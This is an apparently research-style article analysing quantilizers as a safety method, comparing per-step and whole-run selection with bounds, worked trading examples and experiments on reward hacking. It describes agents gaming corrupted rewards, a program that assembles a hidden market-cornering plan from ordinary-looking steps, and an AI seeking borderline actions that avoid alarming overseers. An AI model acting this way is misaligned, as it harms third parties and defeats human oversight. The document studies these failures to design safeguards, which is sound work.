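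This example also shows why the best policy generally has to act at random. A fixed rule that chooses one order for each debt level eventually either stays at one level, which gives a ratio of 5, or alternates between two neighbouring levels, which gives 2.5, so no fixed rule meets a cap of 2. By contrast, an agent that only maximizes reward never needs to randomize in a finite Markov decision process.

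The best policy doesn't need a memory, though. To prove this, Kosoy starts with the best policy of any kind and, for each state and step, averages its action probabilities over all the histories that reach that state at that step. The new policy visits every state exactly as often as the old one did, so it earns the same reward and has the same ratio. Under geometric discounting, she also averages over the steps, which gives a *stationary* policy, one that uses the same action probabilities whenever it is in a given state. She also proves that the guaranteed value converges as the discount on later steps shrinks to nothing, so the model still makes sense for very long runs.

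An ordinary quantilizer samples from the top fraction of a base distribution, but Kosoy's policy usually can't be described this way. In the debt example, its evenings do match the top half of the trader's evenings, ranked by debt, but only because the fund can move freely between levels. Suppose instead that a day of unpaid paperwork had to follow every day of trading. The top tenth of the trader's days would contain no paperwork, yet every policy would spend half its time on paperwork, because the agent can choose only among the visit distributions that the process allows. The policy also doesn't keep a fixed top fraction of the trader's orders at every level. In the debt example, it keeps the better half at three levels and all of them at the other two.

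### Computing it

Finding the policy takes a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Kosoy uses one unknown for each pair of state and action, namely the share of time that the agent is in that state and takes that action, and one more for the guaranteed value, which the program maximizes. There are three kinds of constraint:

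- The shares are non-negative, add up to 1 and are consistent with the process, so that the time spent in each state matches the rate at which the agent arrives there.
- States that the reference policy never visits get a share of zero.
- For every other state, the guaranteed value is at most the expected reward minus η times that state's visit ratio. One constraint per state is enough because the adversary's basic strategies are to put the whole penalty on one state, and every other strategy is a mixture of these.

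Dividing each share by the total for its state gives the action probabilities. The fund with five debt levels and two possible orders needs only 11 unknowns. Computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so this form of quantilization is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. An earlier version of the algorithm could only approximate the policy, though to any desired accuracy.

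### Picking one good state and staying there

In an earlier model, the agent also selects among states, but makes a single random choice. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one of its examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one.

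Their quantilizing agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state uniformly at random from all those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ (delta), goes there and stays. The paper measures *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent earns than an agent that knows the true rewards. The bound for its long-run average regret needs several assumptions:

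- At most a known number of states have corrupt rewards. Let x be their share of all states.
- The agent can reach every state from every other, and can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For any threshold δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below it.

The bound follows in four steps:

1. At least a share 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold, so the chance that the agent picks a corrupt one is at most x/(1 − δ).
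2. If it picks any other state, it earns a true reward of at least δ at every step.
3. Its average true reward is therefore at least δ × (1 − x/(1 − δ)).
4. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √x, which makes the average reward at least (1 − √x)² and the regret at most 1 − (1 − √x)².

The regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.75 if a quarter are (the last two figures are the author's arithmetic). The bound doesn't depend on the horizon because the agent chooses at random only once. The base distribution is uniform over states, and the agent visits each state at most 1/√x times as often as under that distribution, where x is the fraction of states that are corrupt. It therefore ends up in a corrupt state with probability at most x/√x, or √x (author's derivation).

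Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that maximizes observed reward has nearly the worst possible regret. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward also has nearly the worst possible regret, because it can't find out which states are corrupt. It settles on whichever observed value seems best and goes to a state where it observes that value.

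Choosing at random among actions doesn't help as much as choosing at random among states. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Agents that use *softmax* or *ε-greedy*, two common ways to randomize actions, spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state because most actions lead there. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two high-reward states and picks each half of the time.

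Sampling from high-reward policies has the same weakness, since many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Likewise, the base distribution in whole-plan quantilization can be unsafe because most plans lead to the same bad state. For tasks in which the agent can't stay put, Everitt and colleagues define a general agent that chooses among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. It picks one of these states at random and follows the policy attached to it, so a policy that draws reward from many states is more likely to be chosen. The guarantee is often weak. If an agent can be in a rewarding state on only one day in ten, the threshold can't exceed 0.1, and the bound allows a regret of at least 0.9 (author's example). Everitt and colleagues call this agent unsuitable for practical use because of the data, memory and computation it needs.

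### The gridworld results

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantilizing agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. They compared the agent with *Q-learning*, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action, and with a softmax version of Q-learning. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward. The last column shows what an agent would earn on average by picking evenly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile (author's arithmetic).

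| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | Even random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantilizing agent did much better with two or four goal tiles, and its results were close to those of a uniformly random choice.

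With one goal tile, the results don't match the agent's definition. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile pass any of the three thresholds, so all three agents should have earned about 0.45, but the strictest earned 0.049. That gap is too large to be due to chance over 100 runs, so the researchers must have run a different agent from the one they defined (author's inference). The theorem recommends δ = 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25, but it assumes that high rewards are common, and they aren't in this grid.

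Results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because each run depends on a single pick and an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there permanently. The bound also doesn't cover exploration, when the agent visits every state at least once, including any that are dangerous to enter (author's observation).

### Costs that depend on the order of events

A limit on state visits covers only harms that depend on the state. The program that always borrows has a state-visit ratio of 6.5 over 20 mornings. But if the lender calls in the loan after 20 borrowings in a row, the program is still about a million times as likely as the trader to ruin the fund. A designer can cover this harm by adding a count of consecutive borrowings to the state. The count needs only 21 values, but the state "20 in a row" then has a ratio of 2^20, so limiting state visits no longer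 improves the bound.

Even the best policy with a cap of 2 can make particular sequences far more likely than they are under the trader. At the three lowest debt levels, it doubles the trader's probability of each order to borrow. Over 100 mornings it is at one of these levels about 22 times, so a typical run is about 2^22, or 4 million, times as likely as under the trader (author's calculations).

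Harms from actions are easier to include. Everitt and colleagues note that a model with rewards on states can also represent rewards on actions if the state space is enlarged. For a per-step quantilizer, adding the latest action to the state raises the largest ratio of visit frequencies by a factor of at most 1/q at any horizon. In the circle example from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, with probabilities of 30% and 70%, this ratio is 1 for positions alone and 2.3 for positions combined with directions, however long the run.

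Taylor's example of the trader that spells out a hostile program one order at a time shows how easily a designer can leave something important out of a model. The computer that records the orders is part of the state of the world, but a model that tracks only the trader's share holdings would omit it and give a small ratio.

### A process the designer has to know

The linear program requires the probability of every transition between states and the time the reference policy spends in each state. That time is hard to measure for rare states. If the trader reaches some debt level on one evening in 10,000, he does so about once in 40 years of trading, yet the penalty for reaching it depends on that frequency (author's example). The number of states can also be very large. A fund with 20 holdings, each at one of ten sizes, has 10^20 states, so a running time polynomial in the number of states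 is little help.

Kosoy left for future work the cases where the process is unknown, the agent can only partly observe the state, or the states are continuous. Everitt and colleagues list similar open questions, including what happens when the agent's own actions can change which rewards are corrupt. Their simple agent doesn't need to know the process in advance, but it must be able to explore every state without getting trapped.

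*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* removes part of the difficulty by estimating a given policy's state-visit ratio from recorded runs of the reference policy, without knowing how the process moves between states. The method relies on the fact that, in the long run, each state's ratio equals the average, over the reference policy's arrivals there, of the previous state's ratio times the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. A designer could use it to check a proposed policy before running it, as long as the records contain enough visits to the states that matter.

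## When does mild selection at every step amount to strong optimization?

A designer who doesn't know how the process moves between states can still learn a lot about a per-step quantilizer from the number of steps, the fraction q, the base chance of a catastrophe and the quantity that ranks the actions. The designer can learn little from q alone, because over a long run the same q can give anything from near-imitation to near-maximization. The introductory post *explained simply quantilizers* presents q as a setting that people can adjust to their risk tolerance, and describes the chance of extreme behaviour as tiny because the agent picks from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. That description is fair for a single choice, but not always for a long run.

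### Counting the bits

A per-step quantilizer uses at most log2(1/q) bits of selection at each step, so it uses at most T × log2(1/q) bits over T steps. The limit per step is one bit at q = 0.5 and 0.152 bits at q = 0.9, where the agent needs between six and seven steps to use one bit.

Suppose the fund's trader is equally likely to pick any of ten orders each morning. Over 20 mornings there are 10^20 possible sequences of orders, and singling out one of them takes 66.4 bits of selection. A program with q = 0.1 always places the order it ranks highest, so it uses all 66.4 bits. With q = 0.5 it uses 20 bits, or 30% of the total, and with q = 0.9 it uses 3 bits, or less than 5% (author's calculations).

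The cost bound depends on the total number of bits, not on these percentages, which stay the same however long the run is. Judged by its percentage, a program with q = 0.9 never looks much like a maximizer. But after a year of 250 mornings it has used 38 bits, enough to make a particular kind of year about 275 billion times as likely as it is for the trader.

### When the guarantee runs out

A catastrophe that the base distribution causes with probability p is log2(1/p) bits away from certain. The guarantee is empty once the agent's total selection reaches that number, because q^(-T) × p is then at least 1. For a chance of one in a billion, the distance is 29.9 bits. The table gives the number of steps at which the guarantee becomes empty (author's calculations):

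| Base chance of catastrophe in the whole run | Distance in bits | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 | 66 | 688 |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 | 30 | 197 | 2,062 |
| 1 in a trillion | 39.9 | 40 | 263 | 2,750 |

When each action is quantilized at q = 0.5, the bound on expected cost doubles with every step, so making the base distribution's expected cost a thousand times smaller allows only about ten more steps under the same bound.

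The step limits in the table are generous for two reasons. First, they hold only if the base chance of catastrophe doesn't grow with the length of the run. If the trader instead has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe every morning, the guarantee is empty after 26 steps at q = 0.5, 150 at 0.9 and 1,346 at 0.99. Second, few designers would accept a guarantee that is almost empty. A designer who accepts a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, with a base chance of one in a billion for the whole run, can allow 19, 131 or 1,374 steps at the same values of q.

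A catastrophe may still be unlikely past these horizons, but the designer needs some other reason to expect safety, such as evidence that the possible harms are separate or recoverable.

### What ranks the actions

The bound holds for any ranking, but the ranking largely determines whether selection at different steps favors the same outcome. Suppose the trader buys shares in a small company on half of all mornings and otherwise places a safe order that earns 1. A purchase earns nothing by itself. If he buys on all 20 mornings of the month, the fund corners the market in those shares and makes 1,000, and the hidden harm falls on everyone else who needs them. If he misses a morning, other investors notice and the plan fails. At that rate, the trader corners the market in about one month in a million.

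A program with q = 0.5 places whichever order it ranks higher. Three rankings give different results (author's example):

- *Immediate profit.* The safe order earns 1 and the purchase earns 0, so the program places the safe order every morning and never corners the market.
- *Value if the base policy takes over next.* A purchase on the first morning pays off only if the trader then buys 19 times in a row. That is worth 1,000 × 0.5^19, or 0.002, so the program places the safe order. A purchase would come out ahead only if no more than nine were still needed after it.
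- *Value under the agent's own future choices.* With 19 purchases made, the program would certainly make the last one, because 1,000 is more than 1. On the morning before, it can therefore count on the 1,000 and compares it with the 2 it could earn from safe orders. The same reasoning reaches back to the first morning, when it compares 1,000 with 20. It buys every morning and corners the market with certainty.

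Under the last ranking, each purchase is one the trader makes every other morning, but together the purchases carry out a plan he almost never completes. The program can rely on its own later purchases, but the trader can't rely on his. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses the name "Extremal Goodhart's Law" for the failure of a stated goal once optimization leaves ordinary behaviour. Here the optimization goes far outside ordinary behaviour over the month as a whole, even though each order is ordinary.

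All three programs use 20 bits. The first two use theirs to guarantee 20 safe orders in a row, which the trader also places in one month in a million. A designer therefore can't tell from the number of bits alone whether an agent is pursuing a plan.

With milder selection, at q = 0.6, the program that relies on its own future choices buys with probability 83% each morning and corners the market in 2.6% of months, which is still 27,000 times the trader's rate. At q = 0.7, it predicts that it would miss too many purchases for the attempt to be worthwhile, so it ranks the safe order first at the start of the month.

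The other two rankings are not safe in general. A program that assumes the trader takes over will also buy from the first morning if the prize is large enough. A prize of a million is large enough, since 1,000,000 × 0.5^19 is about 1.9. Ranking by immediate profit prevents the program from making sacrifices for a distant goal, but it doesn't stop harm from accumulating when each harmful step is also profitable, as borrowing is in the lending example.

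### Steiner's objection and Kosoy's reply

Kosoy and Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong commenter, argued over this question under Kosoy's shortform, a page of running research notes. Kosoy had proposed an AI that must not put its user at greater risk than the user would face alone. In her proposal, the user's own policy is the base distribution, and the user reports an estimated chance of eventual success. To show that such an AI is possible, she used quantilization over short stretches of time, ranking the options in each stretch by the user's estimate at its end. The AI itself would maximize expected utility under the safety requirement, possibly by a better method than quantilizing.

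Steiner doubted that an AI could be highly capable while taking only steps that people recognize as good. His first example was chess, where computers beat people partly with moves that people judge to be bad. A program might still beat everyone in some population using only moves that this population considers good, but the players could be wrong about why those moves are good. He suspected that this would be common, because computers are so much better at chess that people misunderstand a large share of even the moves that both rate as good.

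In Steiner's second example, a powerful AI calculates that by far the best plan is to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. People find this frightening and forbid frightening actions, so the AI looks for borderline ways of turning off the stars that don't frighten anyone. Steiner argued that quantilizing the AI's actions doesn't help much, because the goal matters so much to the AI that a large share of the best-ranked actions lead to turning off the stars.

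Kosoy first answered that the quantilizer is unlikely to turn off the stars if the probability that the user would decide to do so is far below the fraction q. Steiner replied that turning off the stars is a set of states the AI wants to reach, not a single action, and that the AI ranks each small action by how well it leads there. He described this as a story about why the bound gets worse with iteration, and said that quantilizing repeatedly has much worse bounds than quantilizing once over the whole repeated game.

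Kosoy answered that her AI treats each short interval as a separate problem, in which it tries to do well according to the user's evaluation at the end of that interval. It doesn't choose a distant goal and then find a path to it that stays close to the user's behaviour over each interval. Steiner agreed that he had misunderstood, and that his story fails if the AI only tries to raise the estimates the user reports. He added that this relies heavily on those estimates.

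Under the scheme in the reply, the AI's own view of the distant future plays no part in ranking the actions, so small steps can't add up to a hidden plan of the AI's the way the 20 purchases did. But the factors still multiply. Kosoy gave the bound for one interval when Adam Shimi, another researcher, asked how the quantilization worked. If the user's own policy leads to corrupted judgement with probability ε (epsilon), the AI's does so with probability at most ε/q. Suppose ε is one in 100,000 and q is 0.01. Then the risk is at most 1 in 1,000 per interval. Over 100 intervals it is at most 10%, but only if the user's own risk stays at one in 100,000 in every position the AI can bring about (author's derivation). If the AI's successes lead to positions where the user is more easily misled, the risk can grow much faster, and the general limit is again a power of 1/q.

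The user's judgement has to rule this out. When evaluating the end of an interval, the user must account for dangers that will appear only in a later one, and mistakes must be rare compared with q. If the user overrates 1 in 100 of the positions that the user's own play would reach, an AI that keeps the top 1% may pick only overrated positions. Kosoy's reply to the chess example also relies on the user's judgement. On each cycle, she wrote, the AI finds a short strategy that reaches a position the user considers good but could have reached alone only with luck. Repeating this produces play well above the user's level. She accepted that this method would be weaker than unconstrained optimization and might not compete with it.

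Kosoy also thought that modeling people as good at evaluating and bad at searching was too simple. She preferred to say they are good at both but lack information the AI has. A player who knows a move came from an exhaustive search can trust it without understanding it. She said formalizing this would take further theory.

Steiner later still objected to designs other than Kosoy's. He wrote in another discussion that a quantilizer is safe as a slightly lucky imitation of a person, but that an agent that quantilizes step by step, instead of over a long-term policy, may need little selection to go too far. The result would be an unaligned intelligence that happens to act through human-like behaviours that serve its purposes. He repeated that Kosoy's scheme avoids this problem because it relies on the person to judge expected utility.

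### An optimizer with a few bits of output

Another argument on LessWrong holds that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits. Its author concluded that the idea is a failure, because researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and had mostly decided that this wasn't good enough. The argument has two halves:

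1. *The quantilizer matches the optimizer.* Suppose the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, so that a strategy that takes n bits to specify has a base probability of at least 2^-(n+c), where c is a fixed number. Then everything in the top 2^-(n+c) of the base distribution is at least as good as the best n-bit strategy, and a quantilizer with that fraction does at least as well as the optimizer.
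2. *The optimizer matches the quantilizer.* A pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of samples from the base distribution. One of the first few multiples of 2^n samples almost certainly lies in the top fraction 2^-n. The optimizer only has to output that sample's number, which takes n bits and a few more.

With q = 1/1,024, for example, the chance that none of the first 8,192 samples is in the top fraction q is about 0.03%. Specifying which of those samples to use takes 13 bits, three more than the quantilizer's 10 (author's arithmetic).

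One commenter objected that a quantilizer is safe or capable only relative to a base distribution. Nearly all random motor commands make a robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over them must keep only a minute fraction to make coffee. If the base distribution is instead people steering the robot with a joystick, and they succeed half of the time, keeping the top quarter is enough. The commenter accepted the equivalence and described this second robot as an imitator of people combined with a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed for the imitated person. Using two bits to choose between four ordinary attempts at making coffee is much less alarming than letting the AI send two bits by any route it likes.

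The cost bound supports this objection. An optimizer that uses its log2(1/q) bits to pick one of 1/q fresh samples from the base distribution is doing best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q, so it has the same limit as the quantilizer (author's derivation). If the bits can instead specify short computer programs, the limit depends on whether the base distribution gives those programs any real weight, and a base distribution of human behaviour mostly doesn't.

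Output bits and bits of selection can also differ greatly. A related LessWrong discussion considers a player in an online game. Without a player, the game doesn't receive random keystrokes, so the number of bits the player types doesn't measure how far the player has shifted the outcome. Similarly, a program that only decides whether to approve a merger outputs one bit. If the trader approves one merger in a million and the program always approves, the program uses 19.9 bits of selection (author's example). Limiting the size of the output is therefore no substitute for limiting the density ratio.

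A per-step quantilizer corresponds to an optimizer that may send T × log2(1/q) bits over T steps. At q = 0.5, that allows 125 bytes in a thousand steps and 125,000 bytes in a million, the size of the program that Taylor's imaginary trader could spell out in purchases and sales of one share. The optimizer can also see the effects of earlier bits before choosing the next ones, which makes the channel more useful than one long message sent at the start.

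Whether a quantilizer's mild selection at each step adds up to strong optimization depends on how it ranks actions. If it ranks each action by immediate reward, it makes each choice separately. If it takes its own future choices into account, it can select early actions that make later selection more effective, which brings it closest to an optimizer that applies all its selection to one plan.

### What counts as a step

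Any calculation that uses T assumes that someone has decided what a step is. A language model that writes an answer of ten sentences and 200 words can quantilize once for the whole answer, once per sentence or once per word. The same fraction gives very different limits (author's calculations):

| What the model selects | Choices per answer | Limit at q = 0.5 | Limit at q = 0.9 | Limit at q = 0.99 |
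|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Each sentence | 10 | 1,024 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Each word | 200 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.4 billion | 7.5 |

If the base model produces a catastrophic answer one time in a billion, quantilizing whole answers at q = 0.5 limits the risk to two in a billion. Quantilizing each sentence at 0.5 limits it to only about one in a million, and quantilizing each word gives no guarantee. If the model wrote the same answer as 1,000 separate letters, quantilizing each letter at even q = 0.99 could multiply the risk by up to 23,000. A statement that a system "samples from the top 90%" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the size of the step.

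A designer can adjust the fraction to make different step sizes comparable, just as for longer horizons. For an answer of ten sentences and about 200 words, quantilizing the whole answer at 0.5 gives the same cost bound as quantilizing each sentence at 0.933 or each word at 0.9965.

The word-by-word limit also overstates how much selection usually happens, because many words are nearly forced. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 95% at 150 of the 200 positions, and has many plausible words at the other 50. With q = 0.5, a nearly forced position uses at most 0.074 bits of selection on average, because the likely word can become at most 1.05 times as likely. The whole answer uses at most about 61 bits on average, instead of 200 (author's derivation). The largest possible ratio is still 2^200, but it applies only to an answer made entirely of unlikely words, which the quantilizer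 would almost never write.

Step size also matters in Kosoy's scheme, where it is the interval between the user's evaluations. In a chess game of 40 moves, an AI that selects each move at q = 0.1 uses up to 133 bits of selection, while one that selects five moves at a time at the same q uses up to 27. Longer intervals use fewer bits, but more can go wrong before the user next judges the position.

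A designer can avoid the problem by giving the agent a budget of B bits for the whole run. After each action, the agent adds the base-2 logarithm of that action's density ratio to a running total. It selects at the next step only if the total plus log2(1/q) would stay within the budget, and otherwise it imitates the base distribution. No trajectory is then more than 2^B times as likely as under the base distribution (author's derivation). With B = 10, a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution has at most about a one-in-a-million chance under the agent, whether the agent chooses letters, words or whole answers. The agent needs to know the base probability of each action it takes, which a language model can compute for every word it writes. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities can limit the product of its fractions instead, as before, but it uses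 up the budget sooner.

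## What have experiments shown about selecting by step and by whole run?

No published study appears to have run a quantilizer at a fixed fraction over increasingly long horizons while measuring a hidden cost, so the factor q^(-T) has not been tested directly. Some experiments come close. Carey selected whole recorded runs of simple games. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared penalties on an agent's actions with penalties on the states it visits. Several language-model groups have compared choosing among whole answers with choosing among short blocks of text.

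### Whole demonstrations in three games

Carey altered three standard test environments so that the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. The last column shows how many recordings remain at q = 0.01 (author's arithmetic).

| Task | Stated reward | What the designer wants | Recorded human runs | Runs left at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901, by the experimenter | 9 |
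| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Leaning forward at the ankle | Moving forward without falling | 3,835, by Carey and a student volunteer | 38 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380, from a public dataset | 4 |

He selected whole demonstrations, not single actions. He ranked them by their stated reward over the full run, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to copy those. His text gives fractions from 0.125 to 0.5, but his results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Ecosyste.ms' *Quantilizers*, a catalogue entry for the public code, confirms that the code belongs to this paper, and its example command uses the same fractions as the figure.

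Agents trained only on the stated reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the project's description is wrong to claim that they beat it in every environment. Theory was also a poor guide to where the method would work. The best results came from Hopper, but only Video Pinball meets the condition that hidden effects are never beneficial.

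Four recordings are very few for learning pinball, which may explain some of this. Copying also weakens the link to the cost bound. In Hopper, the players' keys applied full force or none at each joint, but the trained agent applied the average of its predictions, such as a third of full force. No player could have applied that force, so the density ratio has no limit (author's observation).

A copy can also combine parts of different runs. Suppose that half of the trader's best months contain a large loan in the first week and the other half contain one in the last week, but no month contains both. A network whose input includes the date but not the fund's debt takes each loan half of the time, so it takes both in a quarter of months (author's example). Carey selects once per run, but the network picks an action at every step, and the 1/q limit covers only the selection. He didn't vary the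 length of the games, so we can't tell from his results how the cost grows with T.

### Penalizing actions or state visits

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on a flawed stated reward minus a penalty for departing from a trusted base policy, rather than using quantilizers. One type of penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state the agent visits. The other compares how often the two policies visit each state, or each state-action pair. For each type, they tried the KL divergence and the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the agent's average density ratio minus 1 and penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL does.

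The tasks were steering a few automated cars in traffic, setting lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, watering tomatoes in a small grid, and training a language model. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs for the best penalty of each type at its best strength.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | State-visit penalty | Trained on true reward |
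|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | – |

The comparison slightly favours state-visit penalties, which had four variants to choose from while action penalties had only two, but their advantage on the insulin task is still large. An agent under an action penalty gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, because the stated reward put weight on insulin's price, and the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. In the traffic task, however, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy and well behind the action penalties.

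Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the difference should matter more in longer tasks, because a small change in behaviour at one state can greatly raise the chance of reaching a bad one later. Their main experiments don't measure this effect, since they compare different tasks without varying the length of any one task, but a proof in the paper shows how it can arise. Suppose the fund starts almost every run in a safe account, and each morning the trader has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a risky account that looks better by the stated reward. If each morning counts 1% less than the one before, the fund spends half of its weighted time in the risky account. A program that doubles the daily chance to 2% raises this share to two thirds.

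The KL divergence between the trader's and the program's action probabilities is only 0.0039 for each morning in the safe account. If we make the horizon ten times longer by cutting the trader's daily chance, the program's chance and the discount to a tenth, the divergence also falls to about a tenth, but the share still rises from a half to two thirds (author's calculations). An action penalty of any fixed strength therefore becomes too weak if the horizon is long enough. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for a wide family of divergences.

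The harmful program in this proof is a per-step quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks moving the fund above leaving it. Its hidden cost is a third higher than the trader's, while the general bound for 100 steps allows a cost 2^100 times the trader's (author's observation). The example therefore shows that step-by-step selection can do harm that barely shows up in an average over actions, and that this harm can be far below the worst case.

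For the chi-squared penalty on state-action visits, they prove a positive result. Let r be the correlation between stated and true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in its own standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [stated gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

Unlike Taylor's bound, this formula doesn't require hidden effects to be harmful, but the designer must know r. For one choice from the top fraction q, without ties, the chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. With normally distributed stated rewards and r = 0.9, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40 at q = 0.5 and 0.50 at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 it no longer guarantees a gain and allows a loss of up to 1.86.

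Per-step selection loses its guarantee when the same formula is applied to complete runs. At q = 0.5 and T = 20, the divergence between the distributions of runs is 2^20 − 1. The stated gain is only 3.6 standard deviations when the 20 orders are independent, and the formula subtracts about 446 from it, even if total stated and total true reward have a correlation of 0.9 (author's calculations). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework of correlated rewards.

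The two penalty types give the same result for the language model because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. Limiting state visits therefore can't improve the bound, as in the example of the trading cap that keeps doubling. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to give different results once developers trained language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

### Blocks of text or whole answers

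Language models offer the closest comparison between selecting by step and selecting by whole run. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) apply best-of-n sampling to each block of text in turn until the answer is finished. Their scorer ranks the candidate blocks by estimating the reward the answer would earn if the base model wrote the rest, so the ranking doesn't take later selections into account.

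In a test that rewarded long answers, drawing six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as drawing 50 whole answers. The formula for the KL limit gives 2.93 for one choice among 50 and 0.96 for each choice among six, so the answers must have been about three blocks long. The largest possible density ratio is then 6^3 = 216 for selection by block and 50 for selection among whole answers (author's calculations). Selecting by block saved most of the sampling but made the worst-case limit about four times as high.

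On two tasks based on human preferences, dialogue and summarization, selecting by block did worse than selecting among whole answers. The scorer was less accurate than a reward model trained to judge complete answers. On held-out dialogue examples, it picked the answer people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

Mudgal and colleagues also varied the block length up to 32 tokens. Shorter blocks generally had lower win rates against the base model at the same divergence. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), however, blocks of two tokens gave higher reward than either single tokens or blocks of four at various levels of divergence.

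Other studies show that more frequent selection earns more reward and moves the output further from the base model. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* scores answers on several objectives and reports the lowest score. Choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block scored higher than choosing among 16 whole answers of 256 tokens. The upper limit on KL divergence is about 10.2 for the blocks and 1.8 for the whole answers, and the upper limit on the density ratio is 4.3 billion for the blocks and 16 for the whole answers (author's calculations). *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a generator that removes noise in many small steps. Selecting among samples more often raised the reward, the divergence and the computing time. Of these experiments, this is the nearest to varying T at a fixed level of selection,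 but it doesn't measure a hidden cost.

Mudgal and colleagues calculated the divergence for their blocks by multiplying the upper limit for a single choice by the number of blocks. Beirami and colleagues show that the single-choice limit is accurate when every possible outcome is unlikely but can be far too high otherwise. Short blocks are often predictable. If a block has only two possible continuations, one with a probability of 95%, choosing the best of eight samples gives a true divergence of 0.05 or 0.40, depending on which continuation scores higher, while the limit is 1.20 (author's calculations). Some of the apparent disadvantage of short blocks may therefore come from using a limit that is too high for them.

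None of these methods is an exact quantilizer, since best-of-n always keeps its top draw. Mudgal and colleagues use divergence as a stand-in for lost capabilities and for overfitting to the reward. They considered only divergences below 10, because models beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting. By the formula, picking the best of two candidates per block reaches a divergence of 10 after about 52 blocks, and picking the best of 16 reaches it after six (author's calculations). These block counts give a rough practical horizon for block-by-block selection, but a low average divergence doesn't rule out a very large density ratio on a few rare answers.

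### An experiment that would test the factor

Neither Carey nor Everitt and colleagues, whose gridworld agent makes a single random choice, varied the number of selections. A direct test could start with a simulated trader who picks one of ten orders at random each morning, so that no copying errors arise. A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.9 would drop the lowest-ranked order and choose among the other nine. The experimenter would then add hidden costs that the ranking ignores (author's design):

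- a fee each time the program places the top-ranked order
- a loss each time it places that order three mornings in a row
- ruin if it never places the lowest-ranked order, which repays some of the fund's debt

The table gives the program's predicted cost divided by the trader's. The last column is the number of simulated runs needed to estimate the trader's risk of ruin to within about 10% (author's calculations).

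| Mornings | Fee | Three-morning loss | Ruin | Trader's risk of ruin | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.9 | 35% | 190 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 8.2 | 12% | 720 |
| 50 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 194 | 0.5% | 19,300 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.37 | about 37,600 | 0.003% | 3.8 million |

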